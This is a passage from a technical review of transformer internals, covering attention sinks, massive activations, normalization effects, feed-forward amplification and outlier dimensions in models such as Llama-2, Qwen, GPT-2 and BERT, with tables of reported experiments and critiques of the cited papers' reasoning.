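For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in Llama-2-7B, C contains "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was nearly identical at every position in the text. It was also very similar across four other prompts at each of the layers compared (3, 15 and 30). Attention thus adds roughly the same vector at each position, although its formula contains no bias term. This is possible because RMSNorm makes the rows of the tokens in C nearly the same in every text, so their value vectors are also nearly the same.

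The evidence for this step is a set of plots from a single model. Su and colleagues cite a numerical check from a method called KVSink, which computes the first sum at every token and averages the cosine similarities between the results. The similarity was high in every head with a sink, but cosine similarity ignores length. For example, if C contains one token with value vector v, then 0.20v and 0.95v have a cosine similarity of 1, even though the second is almost five times as long. The check therefore supports the claim that the sum's direction is constant, but doesn't establish whether its length is constant too.

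### Massive activations as scaling factors

In Llama-2-7B, the share of attention going to sink tokens ranged from about 20 to 95 percent across heads and tokens, according to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The value vectors of sink tokens were also much shorter than those of other tokens. An and colleagues concluded that the main effect of a larger sink share is to shrink the other tokens' contribution.

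With a single sink s that receives weight α, the head's output is

```
o = α v_s + (1 − α) r
```

where r is what the head would output if its remaining weights were rescaled to sum to 1. If v_s is close to zero, the output is about (1 − α) r. At α = 0.95 the head passes on 5 percent of r, and at α = 0.20 it passes on 80 percent, 16 times as much. Since α depends on the query, An and colleagues call this a context-aware scaling factor.

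They tested the idea by training five GPT-2 models, each on about 2 billion tokens. They modified attention in some models to add an explicit bias and in others to scale the output explicitly.

| Change to attention | Explicit bias | Explicit scaling | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | no | yes |
| Add a learned vector to the output | fixed | no | yes |
| Add a learned vector in an amount set by the query | varies | no | yes |
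| Put an extra learned key and value in the softmax | varies | yes | no |
| Multiply the output by a learned, input-dependent factor | none | yes | no |

Comparing the third and fourth rows isolates the effect of scaling. Both changes add a vector in varying amounts, but the extra key takes weight away from the real tokens only in the fourth. Massive activations disappeared only from the two models with explicit scaling. The model in the last row had no massive activations and slightly lower perplexity than ordinary GPT-2 (26.95 against 27.24). A Llama-style model with 120 million parameters gave the same result.

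An earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues complicates this conclusion. They trained a GPT-2 model with an extra key and value both fixed at zero. This also lets a head scale down the other tokens' contribution, yet massive activations remained. This may be because the extra key's score is always 0, so in a long text a head can give that key most of its weight only by making every real token's score strongly negative. When Gu and colleagues instead used a *learned* key with a zero value, the sinks did move to it. A model may therefore need an easy way to scale down the other tokens' contribution.

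Evidence from larger models also supports the scaling explanation. Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters and capped all activations in the hidden states throughout training. With a cap of 100, training diverged. When they added a gate that can scale the attention output directly, the model trained even with a cap of 10, and its final loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960. The cap also restricted dimensions that are large at nearly all tokens, so the result is not only about massive activations.

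### Where the accounts differ

In both the bias and scaling accounts, the massive values are nearly constant. A constant hidden state gives a constant key, but queries differ between positions, so the attention weight on that key can vary widely. Mean replacement holds only the hidden-state values constant and still lets the weight vary with the query, so its result is compatible with both accounts.

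The two accounts differ on which part of the attention output matters. In the formula above, the bias account emphasizes the term α v_s, and the scaling account emphasizes the factor (1 − α). Su and colleagues count the five-model experiment as evidence for an implicit bias, whereas An and colleagues present it as evidence against a fixed one. A single head can both add a bias and scale the contribution of the other tokens. Cunningham and Cirone found that setting the first token's value vectors to zero damaged Llama models, so the term α v_s is not negligible there, even if the vectors are short. A more direct test would hold each head's total weight on these tokens at its average and rescale the other weights. If varying the scale is essential, performance should drop even though the value vectors are unchanged.

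Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations make a model more robust by moving hidden states away from the points where units in the network switch on or off, so that a small change in the input flips fewer units. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations reduced the share of predictions that survived a deliberately chosen small perturbation from 59 to 2 percent, while zeroing four random ones reduced it only to 57 percent. But zeroing the four largest also reduced accuracy on unperturbed text from 63 to 26 percent, and a badly damaged model may be unstable for many reasons. Replacing these activations with their mean values instead of zero would show whether constant values are enough to restore the robustness.

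Researchers also disagree about whether models need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard them as implicit parameters, constants that the model stores in its hidden states, and found that changes to normalization can suppress them without making the model worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that models with 160 and 290 million parameters developed them again in a separate channel reserved for the model's answer, and treats this as evidence that they have a function. The two findings are compatible if the function is useful and extreme values are only one way to perform it. A model trained to perform the function another way would then do well without them, while Llama-2-7B, which learned to rely on them, fails when they are set to zero.

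## How massive activations form and draw attention

Massive activations appear at the first token of a text almost regardless of what that token is, and in the same few dimensions each time. Tracing a first token through a Llama-style model shows where these extreme values come from and why later tokens attend to that token.

### The first token's path through the layers

Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. A softmax over a single score always gives 1, so queries and keys make no difference at this position, and every head passes on the token's own value vector at full weight. For a normalized hidden state h, the output of the attention block is

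```
Σ_heads W_O W_V h  =  M h
```

where M is the same matrix for every text. Sun and colleagues argue in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that these fixed maps in the early layers turn the first token's hidden state towards a particular direction, and that a feed-forward block further on responds to this direction with enormous values.

To test how much the token itself matters, researchers put every vocabulary item in first position in seven models. Between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the items developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions. Most of the items that didn't develop them in first position were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose input vectors had hardly changed from their random starting values.

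Periods and line breaks reach the same state in a different way. Their input vectors are nearly parallel to RMSNorm's learned scale, so the normalized vectors are unusually long. Many early heads then attend from such a token mostly to the token itself, so it takes in almost as little from other tokens as a first token does.

One or two early feed-forward blocks then add the extreme values. The residual connection carries them onwards, and the blocks in between typically change them by amounts two or three orders of magnitude smaller. Near the end, one or more blocks add values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

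| Model | Layers | Where the values appear | Where they are cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | Feed-forward, layer 2 | Feed-forward, layer 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Feed-forward, layers 4 and 5 | Feed-forward, layer 27; attention, layer 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Feed-forward, layer 7 | Feed-forward, layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | Feed-forward, layer 7 | Attention, layer 40 |

The model still has to predict the second token from this position. If the massive values remained, the hidden state after the final RMSNorm would be nearly the same whatever the first token was, and so would the prediction.

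*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) reports that massive activations appear again at the first token in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B, but does not explain why. These activations may be what cancels the earlier ones, since a block can remove a huge value only by adding another of opposite sign.

### A feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

Each hidden unit i of a Llama-style feed-forward block multiplies two numbers, SiLU(g_i · h) and u_i · h, where g_i and u_i are the unit's rows in W_gate and W_up. W_down then adds up these products for each output dimension. Sun and colleagues observed that SiLU hardly changes the gate values at tokens with massive activations in Llama-2-7B. Without it, output dimension k is a sum of products of two linear functions of h:

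```
output_k ≈ Σ_i W_down[k,i] (g_i · h)(u_i · h)  =  hᵀ S_k h
```

The symmetric matrix S_k has a set of directions, its eigenvectors, and amplifies each by its own factor, the eigenvalue. In the massive dimensions, one eigenvalue λ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If s is the unit vector in its direction, then

```
output_k ≈ λ (s · h)²  =  λ · d · cos²(s, h)
```

because RMSNorm gives h a length of √d. (The paper prints the last expression as λ√d cos(s, h), which doesn't follow from the line before it.)

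If d = 4,096 and, for illustration, λ = 1, a token whose hidden state is unrelated to s typically produces an output of about 1, because its cosine with s is about 0.016 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.8 gives about 2,600. The block therefore produces small outputs for most tokens and extreme values for the few whose hidden states point along s.

The massive dimensions of Llama-2-7B share nearly the same s, so a token that triggers one of them triggers the others too. Their values are then proportional to their eigenvalues, which would explain why the ratio between the two largest is about 1.7 at different tokens. Only the blocks that add or cancel the massive values have such large amplification factors.

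The amplification comes from a few unusual weights. For the massive dimensions, W_down has very large entries at certain units, and the vectors g_i and u_i of those units are almost parallel, so the same input makes both factors large. Sun and colleagues connect this with *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Yu and colleagues described "super weights" that can induce massive activations. Sun and colleagues also cite Oh and colleagues, who found that disturbing the "massive weights" tied to these activations made performance collapse.

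Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced one such unit in Llama-2-7B. Unit 7890, in the feed-forward block where the massive activations appear, has exceptionally long weight vectors in both W_gate and W_up. The first token activates it strongly, while later tokens barely activate it. Most of the unit's weights in W_down are close to zero, but a few are large, including the weight to dimension 2533, one of the model's two massive dimensions.

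### One direction, one dimension or one layer

The derivation depends on leaving out SiLU. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this step in six models by comparing the gate values at the first token before and after SiLU. If SiLU had no effect, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. The table also gives the input dimension to which Mao and colleagues attribute the massive activations, and the sign its value must have.

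| Model | Layer | Input dimension | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 310 (+) | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 (+) | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 (+) | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 (−) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 (−) | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 (−) | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues accept the approximation only for Llama-2-7B, though the DeepSeek model comes close. The approximation fails most clearly for QwQ and Qwen2.5. The test may also be stricter than the argument requires, because it covers thousands of units while the massive output comes from a handful. SiLU leaves a large positive gate value almost unchanged (5 becomes 4.97), even if it suppresses most of the others.

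Their own derivation also gives a squared relationship, in which the block's output approaches x² times a fixed vector when one input dimension has a large value x. The fixed vector is a mixture of a few columns of W_down. For Llama-2-7B, they list the columns of units 10411 and 7890, and unit 7890 is the one that Li and colleagues found.

In Llama-3.2-1B, one example text had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894 at the first token and no other value above 2 in magnitude. The largest outputs in this model are near 400. If the output were exactly proportional to the square of the value in dimension 894, the constant would be 400/8.8², or about 5. The other four tokens had values between −0.76 and 1.03 in this dimension, so their outputs would be at most 5 or 6.

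Mao and colleagues then fed random numbers to the block. Massive activations appeared in the output when they moved the largest number into dimension 894, but not when they moved it into dimension 0 or 1742. Dimension 894 can therefore trigger massive activations even when the input doesn't come from real text.

A single dimension is a special case of a direction, so the two accounts agree except on the sign. The formula λ(s · h)² gives the same result for h and −h, so a strongly negative value in dimension 894 should produce massive activations just as a positive one does. But when Mao and colleagues set the first token's value to −25, the massive activations disappeared. SiLU closes the gate for negative inputs, and a formula without SiLU can't represent this. Sun and colleagues claim the approximation only for tokens that have massive activations, where the gate is open.

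The same experiment also shows that the sink doesn't need a large value in dimension 894, which weakens the claim that this one dimension controls it. With the normal value of about 8.8, the first token received 0.89 of the attention in the next layer. Its share stayed there for every value from −2.5 upwards, including zero, and fell to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below. Other parts of the hidden state seem to be enough to produce the sink, unless a strongly negative value in this dimension counteracts them. Some of the remaining 0.46 would occur even without a sink, because early positions have few tokens to attend to. In a ten-token text with evenly spread attention, the first token would still average 0.29.

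Shi and colleagues trace massive activations to a single layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B) and attribute them partly to the RMSNorm before its feed-forward block. Normalization alone gives all token vectors the same length, so only the learned scale can make one longer than the others. In layer 7, the first token's hidden state is concentrated in dimensions where that scale is large. Part of the difference from Sun and colleagues, who absorb the learned scale into the matrix that follows it, is only in how the computation is written.

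When Shi and colleagues removed this RMSNorm, the massive activations still formed but were much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers and then faded, so the layer can't be the only possible source. Studies also disagree about which layer massive activations start in. Shi and colleagues name layer 6 for Llama-3.1-8B, while Mao and colleagues found them starting in layer 2 of a DeepSeek model fine-tuned from it. The two studies may have used different criteria for the starting layer.

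### Why averaging leaves the first token out

None of this explains why the first token in particular points in the triggering direction. Li and colleagues start from the fact that attention averages value vectors. At later positions, differences between tokens partly cancel, but the first token's output contains only its own value vector. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 independent value vectors, their average has a hundredth of the variance of a single vector.

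In an early layer of Llama-2-7B, with random tokens as input, the variance of each dimension of the attention output across texts was by far the highest at the first position and dropped sharply after it.

They also created sinks at other positions. In one experiment, they stopped the token at position 10 from attending to any earlier token, and it became a new sink. This result fits Sun and colleagues' account equally well, since such a token also goes through the fixed map M.

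In another experiment, they left the mask alone and increased the distance between the token's attention output o and the mean output μ by a factor λ (unrelated to the eigenvalue above):

```
o' = μ + λ (o − μ)
```

Increasing λ turned position 10 into a sink, but multiplying the whole output o by λ did not. Li and colleagues conclude that variance, not size, is the critical factor. However, the modified output o' in the first condition equals λo − (λ − 1)μ, so the two conditions differ only by a multiple of the mean vector μ. The experiment therefore shows that changing the output's direction away from μ matters.

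Variance in the literal sense can't be the trigger, because start tokens are often strong sinks even when every text begins with the same one and the variance at the first position is therefore zero. Li and colleagues used random tokens to avoid this zero variance. A more plausible explanation combines the two accounts: averaging pulls later tokens towards the mean, and the first token keeps a direction that the feed-forward block has learned to amplify.

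This reading also fits the fact that Llama and Mistral models form no sinks when a text repeats a single token, since averaging identical vectors gives the same vector.

### Extreme values without a gated feed-forward block

The quadratic amplifier requires a block that multiplies two projections of its input. To test whether massive activations depend on this amplifier, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the feed-forward design. In these experiments, the sink ratio is the share of heads with a sink anywhere in the first half of the text.

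| Feed-forward design | Largest activation | Sink ratio, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated (baseline) | 3,818 | 46.0 | 10.1 |
| Two layers with GELU, no gate | 3,369 | 69.3 | 10.1 |
| One linear layer | 688 | 58.9 | 12.5 |
| More attention in place of feed-forward blocks | 637 | 73.9 | 10.8 |

Extreme values developed in all four models. The GELU block has no gate, so it doesn't multiply two projections, yet its values were almost as large as the baseline's. GELU and gated blocks make the values grow within a single step, while the linear and attention-only models build them up over many layers. The quadratic account therefore describes how gated models produce massive activations efficiently, but it doesn't explain why training produces them at all.

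The model with the smallest extreme values had the most attention sinks, and the baseline, which had the largest, had the fewest. Once the values are large enough, their exact size seems to matter little because of normalization.

### How normalization makes different tokens alike

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* gives the largest activation magnitudes for Llama-2-7B. If two of the top four belong to the first token and the other two to a period, RMSNorm divides the first token's values by about 47.6 and the period's by about 14.6. The table omits signs and the learned scale.

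| Token | Massive values | After RMSNorm | An ordinary 0.2 after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2,622 and 1,547 | 55 and 33 | 0.004 |
| Period | 802 and 477 | 55 and 33 | 0.014 |

The two tokens began with different meanings, and their massive values differ by a factor of more than three, but after normalization their vectors are nearly the same. If the ordinary values have an RMS of 0.4, the 4,094 of them together make up less than 1 percent of the length of the first token's vector. Sun and colleagues confirmed this in Llama-2-7B, where the hidden states of different tokens with massive activations varied before the block that adds the massive values and had cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

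Making the massive values ten times larger would hardly change the normalized vector, because they already dominate it. Training without weight decay raised the largest activation in Sun and colleagues' baseline model from 3,818 to 12,275, but lowered the share of heads with a sink from 46 to 34 percent.

In the real model, the learned scale changes the numbers. Li and colleagues measured a value of only 1.26 in dimension 2533 after the next RMSNorm, probably because the scale for that dimension is small. This was still more than 260 times the vector's average magnitude of 0.0048.

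### From constant keys to sinks

The next attention block multiplies the normalized vector by W_K to obtain a key. With only two dimensions of any size, the key is approximately

```
k ≈ ±55 · w_a  ± 33 · w_b
```

where w_a and w_b are the parts of W_K that belong to the two massive dimensions, with the learned scale included. A head's key for the first token is therefore nearly the same in every text. Llama then rotates the key according to its position, which for a first token is also always the same.

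A token with massive activations can draw attention because its key stays fixed, while ordinary keys change with the text. Training can therefore adjust W_Q until most queries have a large dot product with that key. The size of the activations doesn't itself produce large attention scores, because normalization removes it before the scores are computed.

Some attention heads have a sink and others don't. Sun and colleagues plotted queries and keys for one head of each kind. In the head with a sink, ordinary queries lay closer to the sink's key than to the keys of other tokens. In the other head, they lay about as far from that token's key as from the others.

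Li and colleagues compared the first token's key with the main direction of W_Q in every head of the Llama-2-7B layer where the sink begins. The main direction is the one in which W_Q can produce its longest queries. In heads where the key and this direction were closely aligned, nearly every token's query had a positive dot product with the key. This shows that these heads favor the first token whichever token the query comes from, although a positive score alone isn't enough to create a sink.

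In the layers of Qwen3-4B after the massive activations form, Shi and colleagues took the first token's input to attention and set the dimensions with the largest learned RMSNorm scales to zero. The sinks weakened but did not disappear. This supports the view that the token's nearly fixed direction contributes to the sinks, although the intervention also changed the token's value vectors.

### A different circuit in GPT-2

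GPT-2 has two features that Llama lacks. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's input vector, and it adds a learned constant b_Q, the query bias, to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the smallest GPT-2 model uses both to create its sink. If x_i and x_j are the normalized hidden states at the receiving and supplying positions, the attention score (leaving out the scaling and the key bias) is

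```
(W_Q x_i + b_Q) · W_K x_j  =  W_Q x_i · W_K x_j  +  b_Q · W_K x_j
```

The last term doesn't contain x_i, so it raises or lowers token j's score by the same amount for every query. It is exceptionally large for the first token. The feed-forward block in layer 1 turns the first position vector into a signal with extreme values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447. In later layers, W_K maps this signal to a key that points in nearly the same direction as b_Q.

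Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, consisting of movie reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of the text gave to the first token in layers 4 to 11. If attention were split evenly, the first token would receive about 0.034.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
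| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position vector | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Set the first token's own input vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Swap the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Zero the parts of W_K for the three dimensions | 0.367 |
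| Zero the parts of W_K for three random dimensions | 0.563 |

The attention sink forms whichever token comes first, but replacing that token's position vector eliminates it. Swap experiments show that later layers respond to the position signal only after the feed-forward block has processed it. Swapping the processed signals reduces attention to the first token to the level it would have if attention were split evenly across tokens.

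The query bias and the three dimensions matter less. Without the bias, the first token still gets seven times the attention it would get under an even split, so the bias strengthens the sink but isn't necessary for it. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other, unidentified parts of the model must contribute.

They also point out that sinks form in models without query biases, in models without position vectors, and in models without feed-forward blocks. For example, Sun and colleagues trained an attention-only model that has sinks in 74 percent of its heads. Therefore, no single circuit can account for every sink, and a change that removes the sink in GPT-2 may have no effect in Llama, which has no query bias to set to zero.

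## Outlier dimensions across all tokens

An outlier dimension is a whole column in the table of hidden states in which most tokens have unusually large values, whereas a massive activation is a single cell. Dettmers (2022), in *llm int8 and emergent features*, gives an example column with the values −60, −45, −51, −35, −20 and −67. Typical values in an ordinary column are −0.10, −0.23 and 0.08.

### Size, scale and overlap with massive activations

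Dettmers and colleagues studied these dimensions in *LLM.int8()* (2022) because they make it hard to store a model's numbers in 8 bits. Eight bits allow about 255 levels. If the levels range from −67 to 67, they are about 0.5 apart, so all three ordinary values above round to zero.

Their criterion counts a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25 percent of layers and at more than 6 percent of tokens. Sun and colleagues applied it to the Llama-2 models in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, requiring it to hold in more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which had massive activations. The criterion largely explains this lack of overlap. Llama-2-7B has massive activations at no more than two tokens, about 0.05 percent of a 4,096-token sequence, so those dimensions would qualify only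 if they were also large at many ordinary tokens.

The two phenomena are less clearly separated in GPT-2. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found dimensions in GPT2-Medium that have large values at every position and the most extreme values at the first token, so a single dimension can show both phenomena.

Dettmers and colleagues reported that outliers spread suddenly as models grew. In smaller models, outliers affected only some layers. At about 6.7 billion parameters, they appeared in all layers and at 75 percent of token positions, with 150,000 outlier values per sequence concentrated in 6 dimensions. Later studies found outlier dimensions in much smaller models, including one with 12 million parameters, so 6.7 billion is not the minimum size for them to appear. The number of outlier dimensions also depends heavily on how they are defined, and every research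 group below uses a different definition.

### Early evidence from BERT

Each layer of BERT ends with LayerNorm, which multiplies every dimension by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva et al. (2021) looked for dimensions whose scale and bias both lay at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, 308 and 381. Setting their scales and biases to zero in all 12 layers changes 48 parameters out of the model's 110 million and makes the hidden state zero in these dimensions after every layer.

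The table shows the effect on MNLI, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dimensions disabled | MNLI accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 84.1 |
| Two random ones, after fine-tuning | 84.4 |
| 308, after fine-tuning | 81.9 |
| 381, after fine-tuning | 70.4 |
| 308 and 381, after fine-tuning | 56.2 |
| 308 and 381, before fine-tuning | 82.7 |

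Disabling both dimensions lowered performance by 27.9 points, much more than the 15.9-point sum of their separate losses, so each dimension partly makes up for the absence of the other. But when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled them *before* fine-tuning, BERT lost only 1.4 points. The task evidently doesn't require these dimensions, and the fine-tuned model depends on them because its other weights developed alongside them.

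Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, replicated the drop, from 84.5 to 58.4 percent across five fine-tuning runs. They also found that the size of the hidden state in each outlier dimension correlated with how often the token at that position occurs in the training data, much more strongly than in random dimensions. The correlation peaked in the middle layers for dimension 381 and in the early layers for dimension 308.

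Tokens with large values in these dimensions also tended to receive more attention from the rest of the text. The vertical stripes on BERT's attention maps usually mark frequent tokens such as separators and punctuation. In an example from layer 10, the stripes disappeared when Puccetti and colleagues disabled both dimensions. The researchers hypothesize that this effect on attention explains why disabling 48 parameters does so much damage.

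To test whether token frequency causes the outliers, they trained three smaller BERT models on altered text.

| Training text | MNLI accuracy, % | Without the most damaging outlier, % |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| One separator per 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Separator after every sentence, many frequent tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

The model trained on flattened frequencies developed outliers that hardly mattered, as the frequency account predicts. It was also a worse model, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference. They conclude that the separator also contributes to the effect, but the second row fits that claim poorly, because the text with about a tenth as many separators produced the most damaging outlier.

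Some independent evidence supports a role for token frequency. *LLM.int8()* credits Gao and colleagues (2019) with a theoretical link between outliers, layer normalization and the distribution of token frequencies. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in protein and audio transformers, which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens.

### Distorted similarity

Researchers often use cosine similarity to judge whether two hidden states mean similar things. It divides the dot product of the vectors by the product of their lengths, so a dimension with large values can determine the result almost alone. Take the vectors (30, 1, −1) and (30, −1, 1):

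```
all three dimensions:         (900 − 1 − 1) / 902  =  0.996
without the first dimension:  (−1 − 1) / 2         =  −1
```

The vectors look nearly identical because of a value they share, although they are exact opposites in the other dimensions.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured this effect in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) and called the dominant dimensions "rogue". Outside the first position, the average cosine similarity between two tokens in layers 2 to 11 was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. Randomly oriented vectors with hundreds of dimensions would have an average similarity of about 0. Any two tokens in the first position had a similarity above 0.99. The rogue dimensions respond strongly to periods and to the first position, so two tokens may have a high similarity only because both are periods.

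Massive activations can distort comparisons in the same way. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two directions account for 50 to 90 percent of the variance there. The largest value in Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, which is more typical of a massive activation than of an outlier dimension. Models whose values grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, needed hundreds of directions to account for the variance.

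Subtracting each dimension's mean before comparing vectors removes any constant they share. In the example, the mean is (30, 0, 0), and the similarity of the remaining vectors is −1. If an outlier dimension also varies widely from token to token, researchers have to divide by its standard deviation as well. That stops the dimension from dominating the similarity, but it also reduces the weight of any information it contains.

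### How the last layer favors frequent words

An outlier dimension in the last layer can change the prediction without acting through attention. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) had eight models predict the next token for 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and collected the final hidden states. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median magnitude was among the top 1 percent of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 such dimensions out of several thousand. Most were not outliers in earlier layers.

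The researchers then set these dimensions to zero or, in the reverse test, set everything *except* them to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, %: full model | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept | Distinct tokens predicted: full model | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
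| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

Zeroing as many random dimensions as there were outliers never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percent. In the first five models, removing the outliers lowered accuracy and made the predictions more varied. With only the outliers left, the models mostly predicted a few very common tokens. OLMo-2, for example, predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 passages. Such predictions are occasionally right because "the" and "a" together make up 7.5 percent of the correct answers.

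The output matrix explains the effect. It has one row u_t for each token t in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is the dot product of that row with the final hidden state c. If O is the set of outlier dimensions, the logit splits into two sums:

```
logit_t  =  Σ_{i in O} c_i u_ti  +  Σ_{i not in O} c_i u_ti
```

The entries u_ti correlate with token frequency in many outlier dimensions, positively in some and negatively in others, but are almost unrelated to it in ordinary dimensions. A common token whose entries have the same signs as the large values in c gets a large positive sum from O. For common tokens in Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to the logit as the other 5,084 together.

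The model must also be able to predict less common words. Macocco and colleagues found that Pythia's outlier dimensions add about 5 to the logit of "the" both in passages where the model predicts "the" and in passages where it predicts "States". In the "States" passages, they add only a little to the logit of "States", and the other dimensions overcome the resulting advantage for "the". The numbers below are invented, except that the 5 is roughly Pythia's value.

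| Text so far | Candidate | From outlier dimensions | From all others | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She opened | the | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| She opened | ornate | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| the United | the | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| the United | States | 1 | 9 | 10 |

After "the United", the other dimensions favor "States" over "the" by 8, while the outliers favor "the" by 4, so the model predicts "States" with or without the outliers. After "She opened", zeroing the outliers changes the prediction from "the" to "ornate", which then wins by 5 to 4. This is why the models predict more distinct tokens without their outliers.

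Macocco and colleagues compare the outlier contribution to a constant term that always favors common tokens. Their evidence for its size is strong, but they replaced the outlier values only with zero. If the contribution is constant, replacing each outlier dimension with its mean should leave most predictions unchanged, as it does for massive activations. Some outlier values do vary with the frequency of the predicted token, so the replacement might have a small effect.

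They also compared how often a token occurs in the corpus with how often Pythia predicts it, on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that predictions rise in proportion to frequency. The full model's slope was 1.35, so it predicted common tokens too often. The slope was 0.74 without the outlier dimensions, and the model predicted common tokens too rarely.

Not all models show this mechanism. In OPT and Gemma, the contributions of the outlier dimensions nearly cancel one another, so zeroing them has little effect. In Stable LM, zeroing them lowers accuracy but makes the predictions *less* varied. Macocco and colleagues do not explain the results for these three models.

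In training checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the preference for common words appears before the outlier dimensions. At step 500, the model had only one such dimension and already predicted "the", "and" and "of" too often. By step 4,000 it had 38, but zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The drop was 3.3 points at step 16,000 and 8.7 at the end of training. The existing preference thus gradually came to depend on these dimensions. Their large values come at least partly from fixed weights, since the dimensions often coincide with unusually large entries in the last feed-forward block's output matrix and in the scale and bias of the final normalization.

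### The opposite result in BERT

Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT predicts common tokens *more* often and rare ones less often when its outlier dimensions are disabled. Macocco and colleagues point out the conflict and suggest that it may come from differences in the type of model or the criteria for an outlier.

The interventions also differ in a way that could reverse the effect. Puccetti and colleagues disabled dimensions after every layer, which disrupts attention and everything computed from it. A model that has lost much of its information about the context may default to predicting common words, as Pythia did early in training. Macocco and colleagues changed only the final hidden state, after the model had processed the context, so they removed the preference for common words without disrupting that processing. Disabling BERT's two dimensions in the last layer alone would help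 distinguish these explanations.

The correlations with frequency are compatible because they concern different tokens. In BERT, the size of an outlier value correlates with the frequency of the input token, whereas in the newer models, the outlier dimensions make the model more likely to predict frequent tokens.

### Classification with one dimension

A dimension whose value is always 30 can act as a constant but can't distinguish one text from another. Outlier dimensions that vary from text to text can. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, therefore defined them by variance, at least five times the average across dimensions. They fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers each. For each model and task, they took the dimension ρ with the largest variance and classified texts with a single threshold:

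```
label = 1  if  x_ρ > μ_ρ + ε,   otherwise 0
```

x_ρ is the text's value in that dimension, and μ_ρ is the mean over 500 training texts. They tried every ε from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, both with the original rule and with its labels swapped, and kept the version that worked best on the training data. The table compares this rule with the full fine-tuned model.

| Model | Average of five tasks, %: full model | One dimension | Sentiment (SST-2), %: full model | One dimension |
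|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 | 91.9 | 84.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 | 94.5 | 92.2 |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 | 91.9 | 77.6 |
| DistilBERT | 80.5 | 63.9 | 90.1 | 54.4 |

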